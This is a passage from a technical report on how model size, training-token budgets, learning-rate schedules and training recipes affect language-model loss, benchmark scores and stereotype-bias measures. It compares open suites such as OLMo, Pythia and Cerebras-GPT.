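The large difference in tokens per parameter comes almost entirely from the parameter count, since the 32B model trained on only 7 per cent less text in pretraining. According to the cube-root loss formula, applied here far beyond the scale it was fitted to, the missing text raises the loss by about 0.001 nats, while the extra parameters lower it by about 0.07. The difference in data is therefore negligible for a behaviour that follows loss. It could still matter for the recitation of particular documents, because the 32B model, unlike the 7B model, didn't complete a full pass through the mix.

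The optimisation settings are harder to assess. The 32B model used twice the 7B model's batch size in every stage, so it made fewer than half as many updates in pretraining. It also had a higher peak learning rate, although larger models usually get a lower one. Ettinger and colleagues say the larger batch partly offsets this increase. They also track training temperature, which they define as the squared learning rate divided by the batch size. The 32B model's peak training temperature was twice the 7B model's in pretraining but half of it in midtraining.

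An experiment on OLMo 2 suggests that the peak learning rate has little effect on a finished model. Walsh and colleagues trained models with four peak rates between 0.0003 and 0.0012 for 300 billion tokens, then lowered the rate to zero over another 50 billion. The four models ended with almost the same training loss, and their average benchmark scores were within two points of one another. Their losses had differed before the final decay, so a gap between two unfinished checkpoints with different learning rates may close by the end of training.

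The models' attention also differs. Attention uses parallel units called heads, which look up earlier tokens by their "keys" and retrieve their "values". Each of the 7B model's 32 heads has its own keys and values, whereas the 32B model's 40 heads share eight sets, which reduces the memory needed to run it. This difference probably matters little for general knowledge, but it could make the models use information from a long prompt differently, as could the 32B model's longer long-context training.

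A less obvious difference is that the final 32B model is an average of two midtrained models, so no single training run produced it. Chance could also explain a small difference in results between sizes, because the Institute trained each size only once. Repeating the larger run would be expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 32B model cost about $2.75 million at market rates, including its training as a reasoning model.

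Researchers can remove several of these differences by comparing the 32B model at the end of pretraining with the 7B model's checkpoint at 5.5 trillion tokens. At these points, neither model has gone through midtraining, averaging or long-context training. Their learning rates have also fallen to similar fractions of their peaks, roughly 11 per cent for the 7B model and 10 per cent for the 32B model. The comparison still includes differences in batch size, number of updates, attention and shape, which come with the change from 7B to 32B in this family.

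### Midtraining narrows the gap between sizes

Walsh and colleagues tested each OLMo 2 model before and after midtraining. The table gives the average over ten benchmarks and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| OLMo 2 model | Average before | Average after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 31.9 | 43.7 | 3.3 | 43.8 |
| 7B | 53.0 | 62.9 | 24.1 | 67.5 |
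| 13B | 58.9 | 68.3 | 37.3 | 75.1 |
| 32B | 66.3 | 73.3 | 56.2 | 78.8 |

The gap between the 1B and 32B models on GSM8K shrinks from 53 points before midtraining to 35 in the finished models. Small models gained the most despite having less midtraining, partly because they had more room to improve. Tests of only the finished models would therefore show a much weaker effect of size on maths than tests before midtraining. Both results would be correct for the models tested, but midtraining deliberately targeted maths, so the weaker trend is little evidence of how size affects maths without such training.

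Part of the gain from midtraining comes from the falling learning rate rather than the selected data. Walsh and colleagues started from a checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens and ran midtraining on 50 billion tokens of the ordinary pretraining mix. This raised the average score on a group of multiple-choice tests from 69.6 to 74.0, and the best selected mix raised it only slightly more, to 75.7. On a sample of GSM8K problems, the ordinary mix didn't help (28.5 before, 27.0 after), but mixes with maths data reached about 50.

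Because of midtraining, "base model" also means different things in different suites. OLMo 2's midtraining data includes instructions with answers. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning to Olmo 3's midtraining data to prepare the model for later tuning. Pythia base models had no midtraining stage. If an Olmo 3 base model is better than a Pythia base model at following a harmful request, the difference may not come from model size or the number of training tokens.

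### Comparing generations

Putting all the OLMo models on one line of a graph would be misleading because their recipes change with size. The scores below, from Ettinger and colleagues, illustrate the problem.

| Test | OLMo 2 7B | Olmo 3 7B | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 41.7 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 61.9 |
| Code | 10.4 | 30.7 | 20.5 | 39.7 |
| Science and medicine, multiple choice | 64.6 | 66.4 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
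| Jeopardy (trivia) | 70.8 | 60.4 | 79.1 | 75.3 |

Olmo 3 7B beats OLMo 2 32B in maths and code, so the change of recipe outweighed a more than fourfold difference in size. The newer models are worse at trivia at both sizes. The most likely cause of this pattern is the data, since the developers chose Olmo 3's training text with code and maths in mind. Token budgets can't explain it, because Olmo 3 32B scores almost twice as high on code as OLMo 2 32B despite training on fewer tokens.

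In April 2024, the Institute updated the first OLMo 7B, improving the data mix and the order in which the model trained on it. The model's MMLU score rose from 28 to 54, although Walsh and colleagues list both versions with the same compute, 10²³ operations. This 26-point gain, made without increasing the model's size, is larger than the 11-point gain from OLMo 2 7B to 32B.

The architecture also changed between generations, partly because larger models were less stable to train. In experiments before OLMo 2, they had more frequent spikes in their gradients, the signals that determine each update, and these often came just before spikes in the loss. Some repeated sequences of text set off a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data. Walsh and colleagues filtered out such text and changed the models' starting values and internal normalisation. In the Pythia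 reruns, only the largest size tested had failed runs, which is further evidence that instability can grow with size.

Comparing OLMo with Pythia raises the same problem. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick very different words from lists of ten, and measured the probability of every possible set of three. For one list, the probability of the most varied set rose clearly over training in Olmo 3 7B but not in Pythia's 70M or 12B model. They attribute this difference to Olmo 3's training budget, which was roughly 19 times larger. But the models also differ in data mix, tokeniser and architecture, and over 16 lists neither family clearly gave the varied sets higher probability.

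A better test would compare checkpoints of Olmo 3. If the checkpoint at 300 billion tokens lacks the ability and later ones have it, longer training is a plausible cause. If the checkpoint at 300 billion tokens already has the ability, the recipe is a more likely cause.

### Base models and chat models

Tuning a base model into a chat assistant can change its behaviour far more than changing its size. On ToxiGen, which tests how often a model produces toxic text, the first OLMo 7B scored 81.4 per cent as a base model. It scored 14.4 per cent after training on example conversations and 1.7 per cent after further training on preferences between answers. Groeneveld and colleagues also tested other developers' chat models of about the same size, which scored between 0 and 71 per cent.

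Walsh and colleagues report a combined safety score, where higher is better, for the chat versions of OLMo 2. It is 87.6 for the 1B model, 93.3 for 7B, 89.7 for 13B and 85.9 for 32B. The decline above 7B may come from size, from tuning or from both, because the tuning data also differed between models. The 13B model's preference data, for example, included about 11,000 instruction-following prompts that the 7B model's didn't. The developers also drew some of the example answers from the model they were tuning, so the data would have differed even with identical prompts.

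Olmo 3 has the same problem. The Institute released separate tuning datasets for its 7B and 32B reasoning models. It then continued reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers, for another 21 days on the 32B model alone. This produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which has the same base model as before. Differences between it and Olmo 3 Think 7B therefore reflect the additional reinforcement learning as much as size.

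### What open data and checkpoints make possible

In choosing web pages for Olmo 3, the developers discarded the lowest-quality 40 per cent within each topic and let the best pages appear up to seven times. The model may therefore recite high-quality text more readily just because it trained on that text more often. Researchers studying memorisation can check this only because the Institute publishes its training text, which lets them count how often each document occurs.

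Open data also lets researchers check whether test questions were in the training text. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies of models with undisclosed data, where reinforcement learning appeared to succeed even with meaningless rewards. They warn that this can happen when midtraining data contains the test questions. They removed this overlap from the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning experiments.

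Checkpoints let researchers compare model sizes after the same number of tokens, or restart training and change one ingredient, as Walsh and colleagues did with their midtraining mixes. Researchers can also fine-tune one model after different lengths of pretraining, as others have done with OLMo-1B. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia models begin to learn word forms, such as plurals and tenses, by about 100 million tokens, but they couldn't find the same point in Olmo 3 because the Institute hadn't released the earliest checkpoints. One hundred million tokens is only about 24 updates at Olmo 3 7B's batch size.

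### Other open-weight families

Researchers can also study scale with model families whose developers release the final weights but not the training data. The table covers three such families from 2024. Its token counts for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 are estimates, calculated by dividing the compute that Walsh and colleagues list by six times the parameter count.

| Family | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
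|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About 15 trillion for both 8B and 70B | 1,900 (8B), 220 (70B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | At most 18 trillion at any size | At most 12,000 (1.5B), at most 250 (72B) |
| Gemma 2 | About 8 trillion (9B), 13 trillion (27B) | 900 (9B), 480 (27B) |

Llama 3.1 is effectively a fixed-token pair. Qwen 2.5 may be a fixed-token suite, but its developers declined to give the exact token count for each size, so outsiders can't confirm it. The larger Gemma 2 models were trained on more tokens than the smaller ones.

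Gemma 2 has a further complication, because its developers distilled the smaller models from a more powerful one. In distillation, a small model learns to match a larger model's probabilities for the next token, which carry more information than the token alone. The small model can therefore perform better than its size and data would otherwise allow, and it may also acquire the larger model's behaviours. If a behaviour hardly changes between small and large Gemma 2 models, it may depend little on size, or the small models may have acquired it through distillation.

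Chat tuning complicates comparisons between sizes in Llama as much as in OLMo. On the safety score that Walsh and colleagues use, the chat version of Llama 3.1 rises from 70.2 at 8B to 76.4 at 70B. But the later Llama 3.3 70B, which they list with the same pretraining compute as the 3.1 70B model, scores 70.4, almost the same as the 8B model.

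## Comparing Pythia and Cerebras-GPT on loss, benchmarks and stereotype bias

Pythia and Cerebras-GPT cover similar sizes and use the same corpus but follow different rules for how many tokens to train on, so comparing them shows how much the rule matters. Dey and colleagues ran the same evaluations on both suites instead of relying on published scores. They measured loss on the Pile's test set, stereotype bias on CrowS-Pairs, and accuracy on seven benchmarks covering common sense, school science and passage completion.

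### How steeply loss falls with size

Pythia's loss falls from 1.793 nats at 1.4B parameters to 1.582 at 12B, or 0.23 per tenfold increase in parameters. Cerebras-GPT's loss falls from 1.997 nats at 1.3B to 1.572 at 13B, or 0.43 per tenfold increase. Cerebras-GPT's slope is 1.9 times Pythia's, close to the predicted factor of two.

The agreement is partly luck. Losses in Cerebras-GPT scatter around their trend by about 0.66 per cent, and an error of that size in each of the four losses would make the ratio uncertain by about 0.16. The ratio also depends on which models the comparison starts from. It is 1.7 starting from Pythia's 410M model and Cerebras-GPT's 590M model, but only 1.2 over the full range of both suites.

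Pythia's 70M model is the main reason for the low figure. Its loss of 2.504 is very high, which makes the suite's loss curve look steeper, and most of its parameters are in its vocabulary tables. Leaving embeddings out of both counts raises the full-range ratio to 1.4, still well short of two. The prediction works reasonably well for models above about a billion parameters but not for the smallest ones.

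The difference in slope nearly disappears when loss is plotted against compute. Over the same range of large models, loss falls by 0.24 nats per tenfold increase in compute in Pythia and by 0.22 nats in Cerebras-GPT.

Average accuracy follows a similar pattern. For each tenfold increase in parameters, it rises by 9.4 percentage points in Pythia (1.4B to 12B) and by 16.0 points in Cerebras-GPT (1.3B to 13B), or 1.7 times as much.

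### Matching models by size and by compute

The table pairs models from the two suites. Each cell gives Pythia's result first.

| Matched on | Pythia | Cerebras-GPT | Loss | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.4B | 1.3B | 1.793, 1.997 | 47.4, 41.0 |
| Size | 2.8B | 2.7B | 1.720, 1.834 | 51.3, 46.2 |
| Size | 6.9B | 6.7B | 1.626, 1.704 | 54.0, 51.2 |
| Compute | 410M | 2.7B | 1.971, 1.834 | 41.9, 46.2 |
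| Compute | 2.8B | 6.7B | 1.720, 1.704 | 51.3, 51.2 |
| Both | 12B | 13B | 1.582, 1.572 | 56.2, 57.0 |

In each of the first three pairs, the two models have the same number of layers and the same width. Almost all of the difference in their parameter counts comes from Pythia having two vocabulary tables while Cerebras-GPT has one.

Pythia does better than Cerebras-GPT at about the same size. Its 2.8B model, trained on 5.7 times as much text as the 2.7B Cerebras-GPT model, has a lower loss and higher accuracy on all seven benchmarks. Pythia's loss advantage shrinks from 0.20 nats where it has eleven times as much text to 0.08 nats where it has a little over twice as much. These gaps suggest that doubling the text at equal size lowers loss by roughly 0.05 to 0.07 nats. Among Pythia's larger models, doubling the parameters lowers loss by about 0.07 nats, so extra text and extra parameters help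 by similar amounts.

At equal compute, the result reverses. The 2.7B Cerebras-GPT model took the same compute to train as Pythia's 410M model but has a lower loss and does better on all seven benchmarks. The 1.3B Cerebras-GPT model also beats Pythia's 160M model, with about a third less compute. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 1.3B model's average accuracy is 41.0 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for the 160M model.

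Pythia's 2.8B model and Cerebras-GPT's 6.7B model, both trained with about 6 × 10²¹ operations, have nearly the same loss. Pythia's is only 0.9 per cent higher, although the penalty formula predicts a loss about 1.6 per cent higher than that of a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. The gap is probably smaller than predicted because the Cerebras-GPT model's loss is about 1 per cent above its suite's trend.

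Models with similar loss have similar accuracy, whichever suite they come from. Pythia's 1.0B model has a loss of 1.845 and an average accuracy of 45.6 per cent, while the 2.7B Cerebras-GPT model has a loss of 1.834 and an average accuracy of 46.2 per cent. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that loss is a good indicator of broad capability.

These comparisons count only the compute used in training. The 2.7B Cerebras-GPT model took half as much as Pythia's 1.0B model, a saving of 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, but needs 2.7 times as much compute to run. At two operations per parameter for each token, the extra compute needed to run it cancels the saving after about 320 billion tokens. Dey and colleagues put the break-even point for most models in the two suites at roughly 200 billion tokens.

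### What else differs between the suites

The gaps above could come from something other than the token budget, because the two teams made different technical choices:

- Pythia represents the position of each token with rotary embeddings, which earlier work credits with modest improvements in loss. Cerebras-GPT uses the older method of learning an embedding for each position.
- Each Pythia layer runs its attention and feed-forward parts side by side, which speeds up training, while Cerebras-GPT runs them one after the other. Earlier studies found that the parallel arrangement makes smaller models worse.
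- Pythia's tokeniser was built for the Pile, and Cerebras-GPT's comes from GPT-2. Converting the losses to a common vocabulary corrects for this, but the other tests have no such correction.
- The 1.3B and 2.7B Cerebras-GPT models use batches about half as large as Pythia's.

OPT helps to separate the effects of these choices from the effect of the token budget, because it has the same layer arrangement and tokeniser as Cerebras-GPT but the same token budget as Pythia. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, with five worked examples in the prompt.

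| Size | OPT | Pythia | Cerebras-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B to 1.4B | 48.5 | 47.8 | 41.0 |
| 2.7B to 2.8B | 52.3 | 52.7 | 45.6 |
| 6.7B to 6.9B | 56.5 | 55.2 | 51.6 |
| 12B to 13B | 57.5 | 57.7 | 58.1 |

OPT's accuracy is close to Pythia's at every size, and all three suites score similarly at the largest size, where their token budgets are similar. If the layer arrangement or tokeniser caused the gap, OPT should have scored like Cerebras-GPT. OPT trained on different text, so the comparison isn't a perfect control, but it is good evidence that the token budget explains most of the difference in accuracy.

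Pythia 12B and Cerebras-GPT 13B are a second control, because they have similar numbers of parameters and training tokens. Their losses differ by 0.6 per cent and their average accuracies by 0.8 points, so the technical differences between the suites have little combined effect on either measure at that size. These differences could matter more in small models, but if the parallel layers hurt small Pythia models, Pythia's advantage at equal size would be larger without them.

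Training with µP would not close the gap either. It lowers the 1.3B Cerebras-GPT model's loss from 1.997 to 1.984 and raises its average accuracy from 41.0 to 41.9 per cent, still far behind Pythia's 1.4B model. Deduplicating the training data makes a slightly larger difference. Pythia's 2.8B model scores 52.6 per cent with deduplication and 51.3 per cent without it, on the same number of training tokens. A gap of about one point between the suites is therefore too small to attribute to the token budget, but the gaps of five or six points between their 1.3B to 2.8B models are large enough.

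### How CrowS-Pairs measures bias

In their paper, Dey and colleagues used only one test of safety-related behaviour, CrowS-Pairs, and did not test for toxicity or factual accuracy. Crowdworkers wrote the CrowS-Pairs sentences in pairs, with one sentence expressing a stereotype about a group and the other giving a less stereotyped or opposite version. For example, one sentence might say that old people are bad with computers, and the other might say the same about young people. The pairs cover nine categories, including gender, religion, nationality and disability.

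A model's score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which it gives the stereotyping sentence the higher probability. A score of 50 per cent means no overall tendency, and higher scores mean more bias. The score does not measure the size of the difference in probability, so a model that slightly favours every stereotype scores higher than one that strongly favours two thirds of them.

| Pythia | Score | Cerebras-GPT | Score |
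|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 56.6 | 111M | 52.9 |
| 160M | 55.8 | 256M | 56.9 |
| 410M | 60.1 | 590M | 57.2 |
| 1.0B | 61.1 | | |
| 1.4B | 61.8 | 1.3B | 57.6 |
| 2.8B | 62.9 | 2.7B | 61.1 |
| 6.9B | 65.6 | 6.7B | 63.9 |
| 12B | 64.0 | 13B | 65.7 |

These overall scores give more weight to categories with more pairs. For Pythia's 70M model, a simple mean of the nine categories would be 60.6 instead of 56.6.

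### Which suite looks more biased depends on the match

At about 1.3 billion parameters, Pythia looks more biased than Cerebras-GPT, scoring 61.8 against 57.6. It scores higher in eight of the nine categories, with the largest gap in nationality (57.4 against 45.4).

But the 1.3B Cerebras-GPT model is closer in compute to Pythia's 160M model, which scores only 55.8. Against that model, Cerebras-GPT looks more biased, scoring higher in seven categories and the same in the other two. Dey and colleagues matched three more pairs by compute, and Cerebras-GPT scored higher in all of them, by 1.0 point at 2.7B and 6.7B and by 1.7 points at 13B.

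Part of these differences could be due to chance, because the benchmark is a small sample of the stereotypes people could write down. LLM Reference's *CrowS-Pairs*, an entry in an online catalogue of benchmarks, puts the number of sentence pairs at 1,508. At that size, a score near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Because the models are scored on the same pairs, the standard error of the difference between two models depends on how often they disagree. If they disagree on a quarter of the pairs, it is also about 1.3 points.

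By this standard, the gap of 4.2 points at equal size is too large to be sampling error alone, but each of the four gaps at equal compute is small enough that it could be. All four are in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because every comparison uses the same sentences and any quirk in them that favours one suite could affect all four.

### Does a fixed token budget give similar bias at every size?

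One explanation Dey and colleagues offer for the scores is that models trained on a fixed amount of data may pick up similar levels of bias regardless of size, while training small models on less text might reduce their bias. They cite Pythia's disability bias scores, which are sometimes similar across sizes, and Cerebras-GPT's gender bias scores, which cover a wider range.

Pythia's overall score contradicts the first half of this reading. It rises by 7.4 points from 70M to 12B, several times the sampling error. Pythia's nationality score rises from 41.2 to 57.9, slightly more than Cerebras-GPT's does. Disability is a poor category for judging a trend. Every disability score in the two suites is a multiple of 1/65, which suggests that the category has only 65 pairs and a standard error of nearly 6 points.

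Bias scores rise with size in both suites, but probably faster in Cerebras-GPT. A straight line fitted to each suite's scores rises by 4.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters in Pythia and by 5.8 in Cerebras-GPT. Sampling error alone makes the 1.6-point difference uncertain by about 0.9, so the slopes are at best suggestive evidence of a faster rise in Cerebras-GPT.

The second half of the reading has more support, since Pythia scores higher in the three pairs closest in size, where it also trained on more text. Taken at face value, the gaps imply that each doubling of text adds roughly 0.7 to 1.5 points. Within Pythia, each doubling of parameters adds about 1.3 points. If both estimates are right, doubling either one raises the score by a similar amount, so trading one for the other at equal compute should change it little.

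### Does compute-optimal training extract bias more efficiently?

Dey and colleagues offer a second interpretation, based on comparing the models at equal compute. They suggest that a compute-optimal model extracts bias from its training data more efficiently, possibly because it is larger.

The 12B and 13B models are a problem for this explanation because they are nearly equal in scale, yet their scores differ by 1.7 points, about as much as the largest gap at equal compute. Sampling error, the random seed or technical differences between the suites must be able to produce a gap this large, so efficiency isn't needed to explain the other three gaps.

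GPT-3 and OPT-175B also differ in stereotype bias, although they have the same number of parameters and about the same number of training tokens. Zhang and colleagues report scores of 67.2 for GPT-3 and 69.5 for OPT, and suspect that one of OPT's main sources of text taught it more discriminatory associations. The content of the training text can apparently shift the score by as much as the differences that Dey and colleagues attribute to compute-optimal training.

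A simpler explanation fits both halves of the reversal, which is that models that predict text better tend to have higher bias scores. Neither token rule would then need to have a special effect on bias. In each of the seven distinct pairs matched by size or compute, the model with the lower loss has the higher bias score. (For Pythia's 160M model, this relies on the loss of its deduplicated copy, 2.204.) Pythia has the lower loss at equal size, except in the largest pair, and Cerebras-GPT has the lower loss at equal compute.

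Loss doesn't completely determine the score. Pythia's 12B model scores lower than its 6.9B model despite its lower loss, and Pythia's 410M model scores 2.5 points higher than the 1.3B Cerebras-GPT model at nearly the same loss. Still, if a small model trained on little text scores closer to 50 mainly because it is worse at language, then cutting its training text is an unattractive way to reduce bias, since a developer could get the same improvement by training any model badly.

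### Doubts about the benchmark

CrowS-Pairs was designed for masked language models, which fill in missing words, and not for models that continue text. Biderman and colleagues note that earlier researchers had questioned the validity of the original version, and they used a revised English version meant to fix its problems. The scores were still noisy during Pythia's training, and the team left open whether the model's bias was changing or the test was unreliable. The later finding that gender-bias scores vary widely between random seeds adds to the doubt.

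Dey and colleagues appear to have mixed two versions of the benchmark. They list disability scores of 76.7 for GPT-3, 76.7 for OPT-175B and 66.7 for LLaMA 65B, which are impossible with 65 pairs but possible with 60. They probably scored the Pythia and Cerebras-GPT suites on the revised version and took the three larger models' scores from the original. This doesn't affect comparisons between the two suites, but it undermines the paper's claim that Cerebras-GPT models are less biased on average than the three larger models. The score for Cerebras-GPT 13B is only 0.9 points below LLaMA's.

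On nationality, the smallest models of both suites score between 41 and 46, below the 50 that would indicate no preference. This seems more likely to reflect a preference for common words than for less stereotyped sentences. If the stereotyping sentence names a less common nationality, a weak model will give it a lower probability whatever the rest of the sentence claims. Better models take more of the sentence into account and score higher, so part of the trend with size may reflect better use of context rather than stronger bias. The tokenisers could also affect the scores, because a group's name may be one token in one suite and several in the other.

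There is some evidence that CrowS-Pairs measures a real bias. Biderman and colleagues retrained models at four sizes, from 70M to 6.9B parameters, with pronouns swapped in the training text. The CrowS-Pairs gender score fell at all four sizes, as expected, and fell most in the larger models. The models' ability to predict words in LAMBADA passages declined only marginally.

The same study also used WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches pronouns to occupations stereotypically. On CrowS-Pairs, the larger Pythia models started out more biased, and the researchers suggest that greater capacity lets a model learn the biases in its text more strongly. On WinoBias, they suggest that larger models show less stereotypical bias because they have the capacity to learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. Whether gender bias appears to grow with model size therefore depends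 on the benchmark, even when the suite and token budget are the same.

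## Separating model size from data with checkpoints and crossed training runs

To separate the effect of the amount of training text from that of model size, researchers need models of the same size trained on different amounts of text. Using checkpoints that developers saved during training takes the least compute.

### Pythia checkpoints at 20 tokens per parameter

Each Pythia step processes 2,097,152 tokens, so a model with N parameters reaches 20 tokens per parameter after 20 × N / 2,097,152 steps. For the 410M model, that is 8.2 billion tokens, or about 3,900 steps. Taking the checkpoint nearest to this point for each model size gives what looks like a fixed-ratio suite.

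| Model | Step at 20 tokens per parameter | Nearest checkpoint | Learning rate there, as a share of its peak | Length of the full run, in multiples of the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 3,900 | 4,000 | Almost 100% | 36 |
| 1.4B | 13,400 | 13,000 | 98% | 11 |
| 6.9B | 65,800 | 66,000 | 60% | 2.2 |
| 12B | 114,400 | 114,000 | 19% | 1.25 |

The steps are based on the parameter counts in the models' names, and the learning rates on Pythia's cosine decay to a tenth of the peak, ignoring the brief warmup. The smallest models have no checkpoint close to 20 tokens per parameter. For the 70M model, the nearest checkpoints EleutherAI saved are at about 15 and 30.

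These checkpoints differ from short runs, because a developer who planned to stop at 8 billion tokens would have lowered the learning rate by then. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the effect of stopping early by using cosine schedules between 1 and 5 times as long as the actual training. Performance clearly suffered when the schedule was more than 25 per cent too long. Only the 12B checkpoint meets that standard, and it is right at the limit.

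The error also differs between sizes, because the 12B checkpoint has had most of the decay and the 1.4B checkpoint almost none. Loss would therefore fall more steeply from the 1.4B checkpoint to the 12B one than it would in a real fixed-ratio suite.

Batch size is another problem. At its checkpoint, the 410M model has had only 4,000 updates, whereas the 590M Cerebras-GPT model had about 22,000 over its whole run. A team planning a short run would have used smaller batches and made more updates.

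Checkpoints are much better for comparing Pythia models of different sizes at the same step, because the models' learning rates have fallen by the same fraction at that point. These comparisons show the effect of size when the amount of data is equal, for any token count up to 300 billion.

### What learning-rate decay affects

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 study's mistaken exponent on its learning-rate schedule. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed the set-up one step at a time. The table shows the exponent at which the best parameter count grew with compute after each change.

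| Set-up, including all changes above unless stated | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match a cosine decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and tune batch size and optimiser settings for each size | 0.50 |

(The 2020 study's raw exponent was 0.88. Its better-known figure of 0.73 includes a correction for batch size.)

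Matching the learning-rate decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the last set-up reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. Careful decay is therefore not needed to find that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

Porian and colleagues found that decay did lower the loss substantially, and by more as compute grew. The two results are compatible because if every model in a comparison lacks the decay, all their losses are too high and the best size can stay nearly the same. This reasoning doesn't apply to Pythia's checkpoints at 20 tokens per parameter, since some have had far more of the decay than others.

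Porian and colleagues studied only pretraining loss, and there is little evidence about other behaviours. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and tested it throughout training. Some benchmark scores jumped when the learning rate began to fall, but others didn't. Lowering the learning rate in OLMo 2 likewise helped on multiple-choice tests but not on maths.

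Individual answers also seem less stable before the decay. Rotaru (2026), in *Neurograf v1*, tested checkpoints of five Romanian-language models on a 1,000-question quiz. Between one checkpoint and the next, tens to more than a hundred answers switched between right and wrong, even when the total score barely changed. Fewer answers switched towards the end of training, as the learning rate fell, but this could be partly because some of the last checkpoints were closer together.

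None of these teams tested how decay affects toxicity, stereotyping or the recitation of training data. A researcher studying one of these behaviours with checkpoints could retrain the smallest model on a schedule that ends at the checkpoint's token count and see whether it behaves like the checkpoint.

### Short decay branches

A developer can get properly finished models at several token counts without training each from scratch. The main run keeps its learning rate constant after the warmup. At each chosen token count, a copy of the model branches off and trains a little longer while its learning rate falls to zero. The main run continues at the full rate.

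Hägele and colleagues found that this matched a well-tuned cosine schedule. With a model of 210 million parameters, a linear decay over the last 20 per cent of training reached almost the same loss as the best cosine run, at several different lengths. A curve that falls quickly at first did slightly better:

learning rate = peak × (1 − √x)

Here x is the fraction of the branch completed. In a run of 20 billion tokens, a branch lasting 5 per cent of training nearly matched cosine. Benchmark averages for the 1-billion-parameter model were almost identical, at 46.26 for cosine and 46.23 for the square-root branch. There is less evidence for larger models, as the team's only test at 8 billion parameters covered 12 billion tokens.

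Training a model from scratch four times, to 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter, takes 70 tokens per parameter in total. One run to 25, with branches for the last tenth of each shorter run, takes 25 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 29.5, or 42 per cent as much. Hägele and colleagues estimate that branching would have cut the compute for Hoffmann's suite to the same proportion, from 5.59 × 10²³ to 2.36 × 10²³ operations.

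Outsiders could also branch new runs from Pythia's checkpoints, much as Biderman and colleagues restarted its training for their pronoun experiment. Starting all eight models at 20 tokens per parameter and training each on a tenth more tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 11 per cent of the compute of the original 12B run. The small models' large batches would remain a problem.

Averaging the parameters from nearby steps takes even less compute, because it needs no extra training. Hägele and colleagues found that averages taken during a long cosine run had about the same loss as shorter cosine runs. However, their best averages covered at most 256 million tokens of training, while most Pythia checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so the method may work less well on them.

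### Tasks on which Pythia gets worse with training

Checkpoints can reveal an effect of the amount of training data that is not visible in the finished models alone. In *Emergent inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen tested all eight Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. On five of the 12 multiple-choice tasks, the models got worse as training went on, and larger models declined more.

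One of the five, Memo Trap, asks the model to give a famous quotation a different ending, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder". A model that has memorized the quotation more strongly may be less likely to follow the instruction. The five also include both versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favors facts over popular misconceptions.

For each task, Michaelov and Bergen fitted accuracy to the logarithm of parameter count, the logarithm of training tokens, and the product of the two. All three coefficients were negative for the five tasks, so further training reduced accuracy more in larger models. Testing only the finished models would show that larger models do badly on Memo Trap, but not that they had done better earlier in training. A developer who knew this could train for less time instead of choosing a smaller model.

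A straight-line fit can also miss a late reversal. In another task, Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes. Accuracy generally rose with model size and training, but the accuracy of the 12B model, which had been among the best, fell late in training.

The statistical tests make these results look more certain than they are. They treat the 64 scores on each task as separate observations, but the scores come from only eight training runs, and checkpoints from one run share a seed. The learning rate also falls as the token count rises, so the trend includes any effect of that fall. A decline within the first 64 billion tokens would be more convincing evidence of a data effect, because the learning rate is still about 90 per cent of its peak at that point.

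### Designs that cross size with data

In a crossed design, researchers train a model for every combination of several model sizes and several amounts of text. Hoffmann and colleagues did this in 2022. Outsiders have not been able to test their models, but newer suites are open.

For *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters. Each size comes in at least three shapes, from shallow and wide to deep and narrow, so researchers can check whether an apparent effect of parameter count is actually due to depth. The team trained every model on 350 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and released a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens, more than 4,000 in all. Deeper models reached a lower loss for the same number of operations but took considerably longer to train on the team's hardware.

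Gemstones also has decay branches at every 11 billion tokens from 11 to 110 billion. Together they contain several kinds of suite, to within the 5 per cent by which parameter counts miss their targets:

- The branches at 110 billion tokens are a fixed-token suite.
- The 500M model at 11 billion tokens, the 1B at 22 billion and the 2B at 44 billion are a fixed-ratio suite with 22 tokens per parameter.
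- The 500M model at 88 billion tokens, the 1B at 44 billion and the 2B at 22 billion took roughly equal compute.

A researcher can therefore measure one behaviour along all three paths with the same corpus and recipe. But the range is narrow, and 2 billion parameters may be too few for behaviours that depend on answering hard questions.

The Neurograf models have up to 6 billion parameters, and only their checkpoints vary the amount of text at each size. Rotaru trained all five sizes on the same 131 billion tokens in the same order, which gives the 160M model 791 tokens per parameter and the 6B model 22. On the quiz, where guessing would score 25 per cent, the finished models score from 35.9 to 65.0 per cent, rising with size. The 160M model reached 34 to 38 per cent early in its run and stayed in that range. More text therefore did little to improve this kind of knowledge in a small model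 that had already seen a lot of text. Batch size also grew with model size, so the 160M model made eight times as many updates as the 6B model.

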